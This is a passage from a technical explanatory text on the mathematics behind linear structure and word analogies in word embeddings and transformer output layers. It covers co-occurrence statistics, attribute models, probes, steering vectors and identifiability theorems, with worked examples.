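All of this concerns one pair of words at a time, whereas an analogy compares two pairs. Applying the last equation to each pair and subtracting gives, for every context word x:

(w(king) − w(queen))·c(x) = log [p(x | king) / p(x | queen)]

(w(man) − w(woman))·c(x) = log [p(x | man) / p(x | woman)]

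(w(king) − w(queen) − w(man) + w(woman))·c(x) = log [p(x | king) / p(x | queen)] − log [p(x | man) / p(x | woman)]

If the equal-ratio condition holds exactly, the right-hand side of the third line is zero for every context word, so the vector in brackets is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, no nonzero vector can be at right angles to all of them. The bracketed vector must then be zero, and king − queen equals man − woman. Spanning the space is a mild requirement because there are far more context words than dimensions. Conversely, if the offsets are equal, so are the ratios.

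GloVe and the softmax version of skip-gram can leave a constant in the third line that is the same for every x. This constant cancels when we compare two context words, so the conclusion still follows if the differences between context vectors span the space.

The objective supplies the first two lines, but only the text can make the right-hand side of the third line zero. Suppose that, in some body of text, "crown" is 20 times as likely near "king" as near "queen", but equally likely near "man" and "woman". An embedding that fits this text perfectly has

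(w(king) − w(queen) − w(man) + w(woman))·c(crown) = log 20 ≈ 3.0,

so its offsets cannot be equal. The better the model fits, the more faithfully it reproduces the mismatch. With enough dimensions, dot products can even reproduce a table of random numbers, in which no relation would have a constant offset except by accident.

In the inference from word vectors to transformers, the cause C is therefore a log-bilinear objective together with text that roughly meets the equal-ratio condition. Extending the inference to another model requires both. The same algebra applies to a transformer's output softmax, with the last hidden state in place of the word vector.

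This account also does not explain how the recurrent network that first passed the analogy test did so, because that network's word vectors do not enter the softmax directly.

### Distances and csPMI

The equal-ratio condition involves every word in the vocabulary, and researchers have looked for versions that are easier to interpret. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, discuss one by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, which rests on a quantity called co-occurrence shifted PMI:

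csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

The idea is to describe the parallelogram through the lengths of its sides. If four points lie in one plane and opposite sides are equally long, they form a parallelogram (or, exceptionally, a figure whose sides cross). But the training objective only determines products of a word vector with a context vector, while the distance between two words involves word vectors alone. The theorem closes this gap by assuming that each word's context vector is its word vector times a fixed positive number λ. Then

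λ · |w(x) − w(y)|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2·PMI(x, y).

If we also assume that a word appears near itself in proportion to its overall frequency, p(x, x) = ρ·p(x), then PMI(x, x) = log ρ − log p(x), and the right-hand side becomes 2·log ρ − csPMI(x, y). The higher the csPMI of two words, the closer together their vectors are.

For an embedding that reproduces its table exactly, the analogy then requires that csPMI(king, queen) = csPMI(man, woman), that csPMI(king, man) = csPMI(queen, woman), and that the four words' rows in the table lie in one plane. The two equalities need only a few counts, such as how often "king" appears near "queen", whereas the equal-ratio condition compares how often each of those words appears near other words. But the planarity condition still depends on the whole vocabulary, because each row contains a value for every context word.

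Allen and Hospedales object that csPMI lacks motivation and that equal side lengths alone don't make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The planarity condition fills that second gap. They also argue against theories that treat word and context vectors as equal, and this argument applies to proportional vectors too. If the two sets of vectors matched, the PMI table would contain the dot products of one set with itself, so it would have to be positive semi-definite. This implies, among other things, that no word has a negative value with itself. PMI tables from typical text are not positive semi-definite. The three-line argument doesn't assume that word and context vectors are equal or proportional, so the equal-ratio condition is better justified than csPMI.

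### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales wanted a condition that also explains what an analogy means. They say that "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" have the same distribution as the words around "man" and "royal" when these two appear together. One set of words can paraphrase another in the same way. They argue that "man is to king as woman is to queen" amounts to the claim that {woman, king} paraphrases {man, queen}, or

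p(x | woman, king) ≈ p(x | man, queen) for every x.

To get from this to word vectors, they relate the probability of x near both words to its PMI with each of them:

log [p(x | woman, king) / p(x)] = PMI(woman, x) + PMI(king, x) + σ(x) − τ.

Here σ(x) (not the sigmoid) measures how far "woman" and "king" are from being independent when x is nearby, and τ measures the same thing overall. The AND explanation of vector addition works when both are zero, because adding the two PMI values then gives the right answer.

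Writing the same equation for {man, queen} and subtracting gives

PMI(queen, x) = PMI(king, x) − PMI(man, x) + PMI(woman, x) + errors.

The errors are the paraphrase error, log [p(x | man, queen) / p(x | woman, king)], and the differences between the two sets' dependence terms, σ and τ. Queen's row in the PMI table is therefore close to king − man + woman if the two sets paraphrase each other and the words within each set depend on each other to a similar degree. The dependence terms can cancel even when each is large, because one set's terms are subtracted from the other's. When a single word paraphrases a set, as in king ≈ man + royal, the single word has no dependence terms to cancel the set's. The log k shift also remains in that case because one side has two words and the other has one, whereas it cancels in an analogy, which has two words on each side.

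The equation is exact for any four words, related or not, so it can explain analogies only if the errors are small. The sum of the errors equals, up to sign, the right-hand side of the third line above. The paraphrase theorem therefore splits any violation of the equal-ratio condition into parts, one of which has a meaning, rather than providing a weaker alternative to that condition. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured that part in real text and found it far too large to account for the analogies that succeed.

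### Imperfect reconstruction

The results so far assume, in some form, that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly. Real vectors cannot do this, because a pair of words that never appears together has a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite dot product can equal. The table is also too large for the vectors to reproduce exactly. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from Wikipedia, which gives a table of about 36 billion entries, while word and context vectors with 500 dimensions contain about 190 million numbers in total. When they trained skip-gram with one fake pair for each real pair, the objective deviated from its optimum by 29.4% with 500 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000.

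A smaller deviation did not always mean better results on analogy questions. In the same setting with 500 dimensions, an SVD of a simplified PMI table deviated by only 25.2%, but skip-gram still did better on analogies overall. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that this is because skip-gram's objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, while SVD weights all entries equally.

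Linear compression preserves parallel offsets, however much information it discards. Suppose a fixed matrix L turns each word's row in the PMI table into its vector. If king's row minus queen's row equals man's row minus woman's row, multiplying both sides by L gives the same equality between the words' vectors. Least-squares fitting with fixed context vectors is a compression of this kind. Word2vec's compression is not exactly linear, but Allen and Hospedales assume, without proof, that it is close enough.

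Fournier and Dunbar tested the assumption on 100 million characters of Wikipedia text, with 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they compared the vector that skip-gram had learned with the one that a linear compression of the word's PMI row would give. The correlation averaged 0.643 and was 0.825 for "king", among the highest. They concluded that the relation may be linear enough for the theory. But they chose their training settings to keep skip-gram as close as possible to a direct factorisation of PMI, so vectors trained in the usual way may fit the theory less well.

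Compression can also create analogies that the text does not support. L reduces a row of many thousands of numbers to a few hundred, so some large differences between rows shrink to almost nothing. If the mismatch between king − queen and man − woman shrinks in this way, the offsets in the embedding are nearly parallel even though the ratios in the text are far from equal. A successful analogy in an embedding therefore does not prove that the text meets the equal-ratio condition for those four words.

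## What the text corpus contributes to linear structure

The training objective does not explain why ordinary text would even approximately meet the equal-ratio condition. Korchinski and colleagues derive the condition from the assumption, taken from psychology, that a word's meaning is a list of attributes and that these attributes determine which other words appear nearby.

### Words as lists of attributes

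In this model, each word has d attributes, such as royal or common, male or female, and singular or plural, each with the value +1 or −1. In the simplest version, every one of the 2^d combinations exists as a word. The attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) times one factor per attribute, and each factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. If both values are equally common, the factor for attribute k is 1 + s(k) when the words agree on it and 1 − s(k) when they differ, where s(k) is between 0 and 1 and measures the attribute's strength.

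The equal-ratio condition then holds exactly. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so the factors for all other attributes cancel in p(x | king) / p(x | queen), and the ratio depends only on the gender of x. For the same reason, p(x | man) / p(x | woman) reduces to the same ratio.

Let a(i, k) be word i's value for attribute k. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum over the attributes:

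PMI(i, j) = C + Σ γ(k)·a(i, k)·a(j, k), with γ(k) = ½ log [(1 + s(k)) / (1 − s(k))],

where C is a constant. (If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the sum gains some terms that depend on only one of the two words, which does not affect the argument.) Every row of the PMI table is therefore a weighted sum of the same d + 1 rows, one of them constant and one for each attribute. In the language of linear algebra, the table has rank at most d + 1. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table, but its rank is at most 9.

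Factorising this table gives word vectors that are linear in the attributes, apart from a constant. The attributes of "queen" are those of "king" minus those of "man" plus those of "woman", so the vectors satisfy the same equation exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two attributes, royalty r (+1 for royal words) and gender g (+1 for male words), and ignore the constant:

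PMI(i, j) = 0.5·r(i)·r(j) + 0.3·g(i)·g(j).

Relative to chance, a pair of words that agree on gender then appears together e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times as often as an otherwise identical pair that disagrees. For royalty, the factor is e ≈ 2.7. In the table below, the columns are context words, and the last two rows show the offsets after a change to the formula.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
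| king | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| queen | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| man | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| woman | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| king − queen | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| man − woman | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| king − queen, with interaction | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| man − woman, with interaction | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The royalty terms cancel in both offsets, which leaves 0.6·g(j) for each. Word vectors with the coordinates √0.5·r and √0.3·g have dot products that match the table, and the four vectors form a rectangle. A one-dimensional embedding would keep the stronger attribute, royalty, and give "king" and "queen" the same vector, so it could not capture analogies about gender.

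If royalty and gender also interact, the formula gains the term 0.1·(r(i)g(i))·(r(j)g(j)). The product r·g is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man". The offset king − queen becomes 0.6·g(j) + 0.2·r(j)g(j), while man − woman becomes 0.6·g(j) − 0.2·r(j)g(j). The two offsets are no longer equal, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram. In such a text, "prince" and "princess" would separate "king" from "queen" more sharply than "boy" and "girl" do, while "boy" and "girl" would separate "man" from "woman" more sharply.

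The interaction gives the word vectors a third coordinate, √0.1·r·g, and the angle between the two offsets grows from zero to 60 degrees. The point king − man + woman is now exactly as close to "king" as to "queen". The analogy would still pass the usual test, because that test excludes "king" as an answer. The table now has rank 3, which is no more than d + 1, so low rank does not guarantee parallelograms.

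Compressing the vectors to two dimensions removes the weakest coordinate, which here is the interaction, so the parallelogram closes again. If the interaction were stronger than one of the attributes, compression would remove that attribute instead.

### Tests on Wikipedia and in simulations

Without the logarithm, each entry of the table in the original example, before the added interaction, would be proportional to

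(1 + s(r)·r(i)r(j)) · (1 + s(g)·g(i)g(j)).

Multiplying this out produces the interaction term s(r)s(g)·(r(i)g(i))(r(j)g(j)). The raw ratios therefore distort the parallelogram even if the attributes are independent, and taking the logarithm removes the distortion.

Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, using co-occurrences among 10,000 words and the 19,544 analogy questions from 2013. They factorised the raw ratios P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) and, separately, their logarithms, after adding 0.01 to avoid log 0. The logarithms gave better analogies, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. Correct answers already appeared with few dimensions.

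These results fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. GloVe's designers had also found that logarithms help. Another possible reason they help is that a few very large ratios dominate a least-squares fit, and logarithms shrink those ratios whether or not words have independent attributes.

The tests of robustness to noise and missing words used simulated text. With eight attributes, analogies based on logarithms could remain highly accurate when random errors in the PMI values had a standard deviation of about one. With twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table of word pairs, and also added noise. Accuracy was still excellent once the embedding had at least as many dimensions as attributes.

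The reason is that an attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. An eigenvalue measures how much of the table one direction accounts for, so in a large vocabulary the attributes stand out clearly from the noise. An embedding with too many dimensions, however, begins to include the noise.

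This argument covers errors that are independent from one pair of words to the next, but not interactions between attributes. More text or a larger vocabulary would not remove these interactions, because their eigenvalues grow as fast as those of the attributes themselves. Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification and note that it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

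### Removing the word pairs

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether embeddings learn a relation, such as the one between "king" and "queen", from sentences that contain both words. For each relation, they deleted every sentence that contained a related pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal, from a three-billion-token collection of web text and trained CBOW vectors on the rest.

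Deleting sentences also makes the individual words rarer, so another version replaced every deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. A stricter version replaced all sentences that contained any two words from the relation's word list, so that even "Portugal" and "Spain" never appeared in the same sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Relation | Full text | Related pairs replaced | Any two listed words replaced |
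|---|---|---|---|
| Family terms | 91.1 | 82.0 | 72.9 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 32.7 | 33.6 |
| Average of six semantic relations, 2013 test | 51.9 | 43.9 | 42.7 |
| Opposites such as "before" and "after" (BATS) | 27.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| Average of 20 semantic relations, BATS | 18.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |

Most of the accuracy remains, so most of the evidence for these relations must come from other sentences. In the attribute model, this is because the offset king − queen depends on how each word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary, and the entry for "king" near "queen" is only one of thousands. With eight attributes, resetting the PMI of all pairs that differ only in gender changes 256 of the 65,536 entries. Korchinski and colleagues also set the entries for the related pairs to zero in their Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell very little.

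In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed all co-occurrences between months, and the embeddings still put the months in the right order around a circle. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" supplied the missing information.

However, some losses were much larger than the average, and accuracy for capitals fell by about a third. Chiang and colleagues give the example of Australia, Canberra and Spain. After the deletion, the correct answer, "Madrid", was the fifth-nearest word, and the two nearest were "Barcelona" and "Valencia". It seems that the rest of the corpus is enough to establish what kind of word the answer should be, here a large Spanish city, while the exact pairing depends more on sentences that mention both words. Accuracy for family terms fell less, perhaps because gender affects so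 many other words in the text.

### The random-walk account

An older theory, from *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016), explains the regularity by modeling how text is generated. In this model, a "discourse vector" c represents the current topic and moves slowly and randomly over a sphere. At each step, the model produces word w with probability proportional to exp(c·v(w)), where v(w) is the word's vector. A transformer's output layer has the same form, with the hidden state in place of c, but the transformer computes its hidden state from the text, whereas c drifts at random.

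The key assumption is isotropy, which means that the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. The total that turns the exponentials into probabilities is then almost the same for every topic, so it can be treated as a constant Z. Averaging exp(c·v) over all topics gives approximately exp(|v|²/2d), where d is now the number of dimensions. Two neighbouring words share almost the same topic, so their vectors add up inside the exponential:

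log p(w) ≈ |v(w)|²/2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v(w) + v(w′)|²/2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the second line gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w)·v(w′)/d. Levy and Goldberg assumed that vectors had enough dimensions to fit every word pair. The random walk model is a reason to expect a similar result in low dimensions.

However, it does not explain the equal-ratio condition. Arora and colleagues assume that the condition holds for a relation, apart from noise, and explain why analogies can work even if the noise is large. Each context word supplies one equation for the offset between two word vectors. Their vocabulary had 68,430 words after they excluded rare ones, so a 300-dimensional offset would have to satisfy 68,430 equations. If the vectors are isotropic enough and the errors don't line up with them, most of the errors average out. This multiplies the relative error by about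 √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words, which here reduces it by a factor of about 15.

Korchinski and colleagues object that perfect isotropy would give the PMI table d identical eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of real tables vary widely. In the attribute model, they vary because some attributes influence co-occurrence more than others. Korchinski and colleagues also find it implausible that the geometry of the word space would have nothing to do with relations such as gender, since the table's leading eigenvectors correspond to meanings.

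The measurements in Arora and colleagues' 2016 paper partly support the first objection. The smallest singular value of their matrix of word vectors was 11, and the quadratic mean of all the singular values was 34.3. Eigenvalues are the squares of singular values, so the average eigenvalue was almost ten times the smallest. For CBOW vectors it was about a hundred times. But the noise argument works without perfect isotropy as long as the smallest singular value is at least some fixed fraction of the mean, and a third is enough. The objection therefore rules out the idealised random walk, but not the explanation of how noise averages out.

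Real offsets are not exactly parallel, whichever theory explains them. For each relation in the 2013 test, Arora and colleagues computed the main direction that the offsets share. On average, an offset had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with this direction. If the rest of each offset were random, two offsets from the same relation would have a cosine similarity of about 0.26, whereas the attribute model predicts 1.

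### Does the same text lead to the same structure?

Word2vec and transformers have very different architectures, but they learn from similar text. If the regularity is in the text, any model that predicts the text well has to reproduce it. A transformer that gave "crown", "he" and every other word the right probability near "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" would produce the same probability ratios as a table of co-occurrence counts. On this view, linear word vectors and linear structure in transformers have a common cause, so finding one is evidence for the other.

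Researchers could have made this argument in 2022. They knew that recurrent and feedforward networks, trained on the same news text as CBOW and skip-gram, also learned word vectors that solved analogies. Chiang and colleagues had also found that the relevant information is spread across the corpus, so a model would not need to see particular sentences to learn it.

Two studies from 2026 strengthen the argument. Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two of the 48 contiguous US states appear together in text depends only on the distance between them. The main components this assumption predicts agreed well with those of word embeddings and of a large language model's internal representations. Their theory also implies that a linear probe can recover a place's coordinates from its word vector. They cite earlier work finding that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before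 those of longer combinations, which would give pairs an early influence on what the models represent.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied a similar analysis to categories such as "animal" and "bird". They assumed that words appear together more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. If so, the second-largest component of variation should separate broad groups, such as plants from animals, and later components should separate finer groups. They found this pattern in word vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a small language model, where the match was far closer than with shuffled words. Unembeddings belong to the output layer, so we can infer little from this result about the layers below it.

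The common-cause argument has a gap, because the text constrains what a model predicts but not how the model stores the information. Suppose a network gives "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" four vectors at right angles to each other. The offsets king − queen and man − woman are also at right angles, but a later nonlinear layer can still turn each vector into the correct predictions, with all the ratios equal. The network has learned the regularity perfectly, but its word vectors contain no parallelogram. Word2vec cannot do this, because its predictions depend on its vectors only through dot products.

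A network might still develop a shared gender direction, because it could then learn one response to that direction and use it for many words. But that would depend on the network's training or architecture as well as on the regularity of the text.

The theories also describe pairs of words, whereas a transformer predicts the next token from a whole passage. Pair counts ignore word order and combine all of a word's meanings in a single row, while a hidden state can reflect the meaning that fits the passage. Hidden states could therefore be more or less regular than pair statistics suggest. Nava and Wyart exclude ambiguous words from their analysis and leave the training of transformers as an open problem.

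Karkada and colleagues report a case in which context makes the structure more regular. "May" is also a common verb, and they left it out when they plotted the months in word embeddings. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, a language model's hidden states for the months come closer to forming a circle as they pass through the layers. Pair counts alone cannot explain this, because they are the same for every prompt and every layer.

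## Next-token prediction and the transformer's output layer

A transformer's output layer is log-bilinear, as word2vec is, and most theories of linear structure in transformers start from that layer.

### The same formula with a different input

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens after the same text x cancels the total Z(x), which leaves

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = h(x)·(u(queen) − u(king)).

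The left-hand side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". If it is 2, "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king". The difference between two unembeddings is therefore an exact linear probe for which of the two tokens the model favours. This is true of any two tokens, including unrelated ones such as "queen" and "seven", and even of an untrained network. To represent a concept, however, the same direction has to work as a probe for many pairs of tokens.

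| | Skip-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One word | All the preceding text |
| Input vector | Word vector, from a table | Last hidden state, computed by every layer |
| Prediction | Each nearby word, on either side | The next token |
| Output vector | Context vector, from a table | Unembedding, from a table |
| Score | Dot product | Dot product |

The important difference between skip-gram and a transformer is in the input vector. Skip-gram learns a separate vector for each word, and each word occurs often enough to count its neighbours. Most long texts occur only once, so a transformer has no such table of counts to factorise. It computes the hidden state h(x) of each text x with weights that all texts share, so a training step that changes one text's hidden state also changes those of others.

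The argument for parallel offsets in word vectors also applies to the transformer's output vectors. The differences u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) are equal if the hidden states span the space and, after every text, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the log-odds of "woman" against "man". By Bayes' rule, this condition on the log-odds is the equal-ratio condition with whole texts in place of context words, apart from a constant that depends on how common the four words are.

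The condition is harder to meet when the context is a whole text rather than a single word. "In chess, the most powerful piece is the" makes "queen" much more likely than "king", but it doesn't make "woman" similarly more likely than "man". Co-occurrence counts average over such texts, whereas a transformer's predictions have to fit each one separately.

Differences can also be parallel without being equally long. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that two unembedding differences are parallel exactly when their log-odds are proportional by the same factor for every text. For example, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" might always be twice those of "woman" over "man". The theorem covers only the part of the space that affects the predictions.

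### What the objective leaves free

The training loss depends on the vectors only through the dot products h(x)·u(y), and many sets of vectors have the same dot products. Park and colleagues multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every last hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ:

(A⁻ᵀh(x))·(A u(y)) = h(x)·u(y).

None of the probabilities change. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves them unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a text by the same amount.

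Suppose that the direction for female is (1, 0), the direction for French is (0, 1), and a hidden state is (2, 3). The dot products are 2 and 3. Let A add each direction's second coordinate to its first. The directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the hidden state becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the directions has shrunk from 90 to 45 degrees.

Parallel differences stay parallel under this change. If u(queen) − u(king) is a multiple of u(woman) − u(man), it is still the same multiple after both are multiplied by A. The objective can therefore determine whether differences are parallel, but not whether the directions for two concepts are at right angles. The same is true of skip-gram, where one can multiply the word vectors by A and the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ. An exact analogy stays exact, but when the arithmetic only comes close to "queen", the nearest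 word by cosine similarity can depend on coordinates that the objective does not fix.

In many transformers this freedom is built into the weights. After the last normalisation, the network multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the same coordinate of every unembedding leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the angles between unembeddings.

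Yao and colleagues show that this kind of freedom depends on where in the network one reads the vectors. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply all queries by a matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. Angles between queries therefore have no fixed meaning. This change leaves the residual stream the same, so it is no objection to comparing angles there.

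### From parallel differences to probes and steering

Park and colleagues use the output formula to connect the three meanings of "linear representation". They define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a direction in the unembedding space if the differences between the paired words' unembedding vectors are all positive multiples of one vector.

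Their first theorem is that this vector is also a linear probe. Given that the next token is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds are the dot product of h(x) with the gender direction, times a positive number that may differ between word pairs. This follows in one line from the formula above.

Steering requires a different vector. Adding v to the hidden state adds v·(u(queen) − u(king)) to the log-odds of "queen" over "king". A steering vector for gender therefore needs a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that should stay the same. In the example above, after the change of coordinates, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the scores for female and French by 1 each. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the score for female by 1 and leaves the score for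 French unchanged.

In the original coordinates, the two concepts were at right angles, so (1, 0) would have served as both probe and steering vector. Park and colleagues look for coordinates with this property, but they require right angles only between concepts that can vary independently, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian cannot vary independently, because a word cannot undergo both.

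To find such coordinates without listing every concept, Park and colleagues assume that two freely varying concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Knowing that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, multiplying a concept's direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all unembeddings turns it into a steering vector. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these numbers to one and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

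"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using only words that are a single token in that model. The test covered 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, four pairs of languages and one for word frequency. For each word pair, the paper averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference extended in that direction. Real pairs were substantially better aligned than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

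The direction from French to Spanish also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. In a steering test, the most likely next token after "Long live the" was "king". Adding the steering vector for female made "Queen" the most likely token at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2. At higher strengths, "king" dropped out of the top five.

These results concern only the last hidden state and the unembeddings. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. Even at the last layer, their theorems assume parallel differences without explaining why the differences are parallel. The steering result also follows partly from algebra, since adding any vector to the last hidden state changes every log-odds linearly. It is still informative because a vector computed from word pairs changes one concept and leaves the others largely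 unchanged.

The two words in a pair often differ in more than the intended concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that this ambiguity makes it hard to isolate a concept from word pairs alone. Other concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. Park and others therefore extended the definitions to cover them in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

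*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the right angles reported in both works appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Near-right angles are weak evidence in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 2's hidden states, because two random directions there typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64. The objection does not affect the finding of parallel differences, because Park and colleagues compared those with random word pairs.

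### When two models must share their linear structure

Very different networks can give the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues ask whether a linear property of one must then appear in the other.

The simplest case assumes that both models have d dimensions and that one of them meets a diversity condition. This condition requires the model's last hidden states to span all d dimensions, and the differences between its unembeddings to do the same. Marconato and colleagues credit the result for this case to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021).

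The proof uses only linear algebra. The diverse model has d tokens whose unembedding differences from some reference token are linearly independent. The log-odds of these tokens against the reference token give d linear equations that determine h(x) uniquely. The second model has the same log-odds, and they are linear in its hidden state. Each hidden state of the diverse model is therefore a fixed matrix times the corresponding hidden state of the second, and the diversity condition makes the matrix invertible. The two models' hidden states can then differ only by the change of coordinates A, so parallel differences in one model are parallel in the other.

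Without diversity, the models can differ much more. If hidden states have three coordinates but every unembedding has a zero in the third, the third coordinate has no effect on the predictions. It could be any nonlinear function of the text, and it could distort a parallelogram of hidden states without changing any probability. Only the part of the vectors that affects the dot products is fixed up to a linear map.

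Marconato and colleagues' "all or none" theorem covers this more general case, including models with different numbers of dimensions. It concerns questions appended to a text, such as "What is the written language?" after "All roads lead to Rome". A model represents the question linearly if, in the part of the space relevant to the answer, the hidden state after the text and question is an affine function of the hidden state after the text alone (a matrix times that state, plus a fixed vector). If one model represents a question linearly, so does every model with the same probabilities, provided that the relevant parts of both the hidden states and the unembeddings lie within the part of the space that affects the predictions, which is always true under the diversity condition.

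The theorem also covers a kind of linear probe. If a model represents the question "Is the text written in English?" linearly, a probe on the hidden state of the text alone can predict the probabilities the model would assign to "yes" and "no" if asked.

All of this applies to the last hidden state and requires the two models to give exactly the same probabilities over the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that trained models may lack the capacity to match the true distribution of text. The theorem also cannot show that a transformer shares word2vec's linear structure, because the two make different kinds of prediction and so do not produce the same distribution. Even for models that do, the theorem shows only that all or none of them have a given linear structure, not which. If nonlinear structure fits the distribution, all the equivalent models have that instead.

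Researchers still often see parallel structure in plots of whole vectors, including any parts that don't affect predictions. Marconato and colleagues infer that distortions in those parts must be small. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that the training algorithm or architecture favours the more regular models.

### A model of text with binary concepts

Jiang and colleagues try to explain where the linear structure comes from. They describe language with m binary concepts, such as royal or female. Every token fixes the value of all m concepts, and no two tokens have the same values. A text fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". The text influences the next token only through the concepts it fixes.

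This is close to the attribute model that Korchinski and colleagues later used for word embeddings, except that the input here is a partial list of attributes. With m concepts, there are 2^m tokens, because each concept is on or off in a token, and 3^m kinds of text, because a text can also leave a concept open. Seven concepts give 128 tokens and 2,187 kinds of text. Training can adjust the hidden state for each kind of text independently, so h is a lookup table, as in word2vec.

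Theorem 3 in their paper deals with texts that leave a concept open. For gender, it assumes that the log-odds between two tokens that differ only in gender are the same for every such pair and after every such text. By the same argument as for word vectors, u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) are equal within the space that these texts' hidden states span, but may differ outside it.

Jiang and colleagues justify the assumption for concepts that are statistically independent in the training data. But the assumption also covers tokens that the preceding text rules out. If the text requires the next word to refer to royalty, "man" and "woman" both have zero probability in their model, so the data don't determine the ratio of their probabilities. The theorem still requires the trained network to get this ratio right.

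If concepts depend on each other, the differences for one concept need not be parallel. A generalisation of the theorem shows that they lie in a space of at most 2^n dimensions, where n is the number of other concepts on which the concept directly depends. This bound is only eight dimensions for n = 3, but it reaches 4,096 for n = 12. Hidden states in the smallest Llama 2 have 4,096 dimensions, so the bound no longer restricts where the differences can lie.

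### How gradient descent aligns the differences

Other texts fix the value of a concept, such as gender. If the gender is female, "king" should have zero probability as the next word, but a softmax cannot output exactly zero. Reaching zero would require infinite log-odds of "queen" over "king", so gradient descent keeps raising the log-odds for as long as training lasts.

Theorem 4 isolates this part of training. It holds two hidden states fixed, h(f) for a text that fixes only that the next token is female, and h(m) for one that fixes only that it is male. Let Δ be the unembedding difference, female minus male, for one pair of tokens. Training minimises the sum over all pairs of

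exp(−Δ·h(f)) + exp(Δ·h(m)).

Each Δ acts as a linear classifier that should give h(f) a positive score and h(m) a negative one. By an earlier theorem, gradient descent on this loss turns Δ towards the maximum-margin direction, which keeps both scores as far from zero as possible for a given length of Δ. That direction depends only on the hidden states h(f) and h(m), which all pairs share, so all their differences end up pointing the same way.

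For example, let h(f) = (1, 1) and h(m) = (−1, 1). Suppose that the difference vector for "queen" and "king" starts at (0, 1) and the one for "woman" and "man" starts opposite it, at (0, −1). In both, training increases the first coordinate without limit and shrinks the second towards zero, so both approach the direction (1, 0). The loss does not require this direction, since a vector in the direction (2, 1) would also drive it to zero if it grew long enough. The vectors approach (1, 0) because of an implicit bias of gradient descent.

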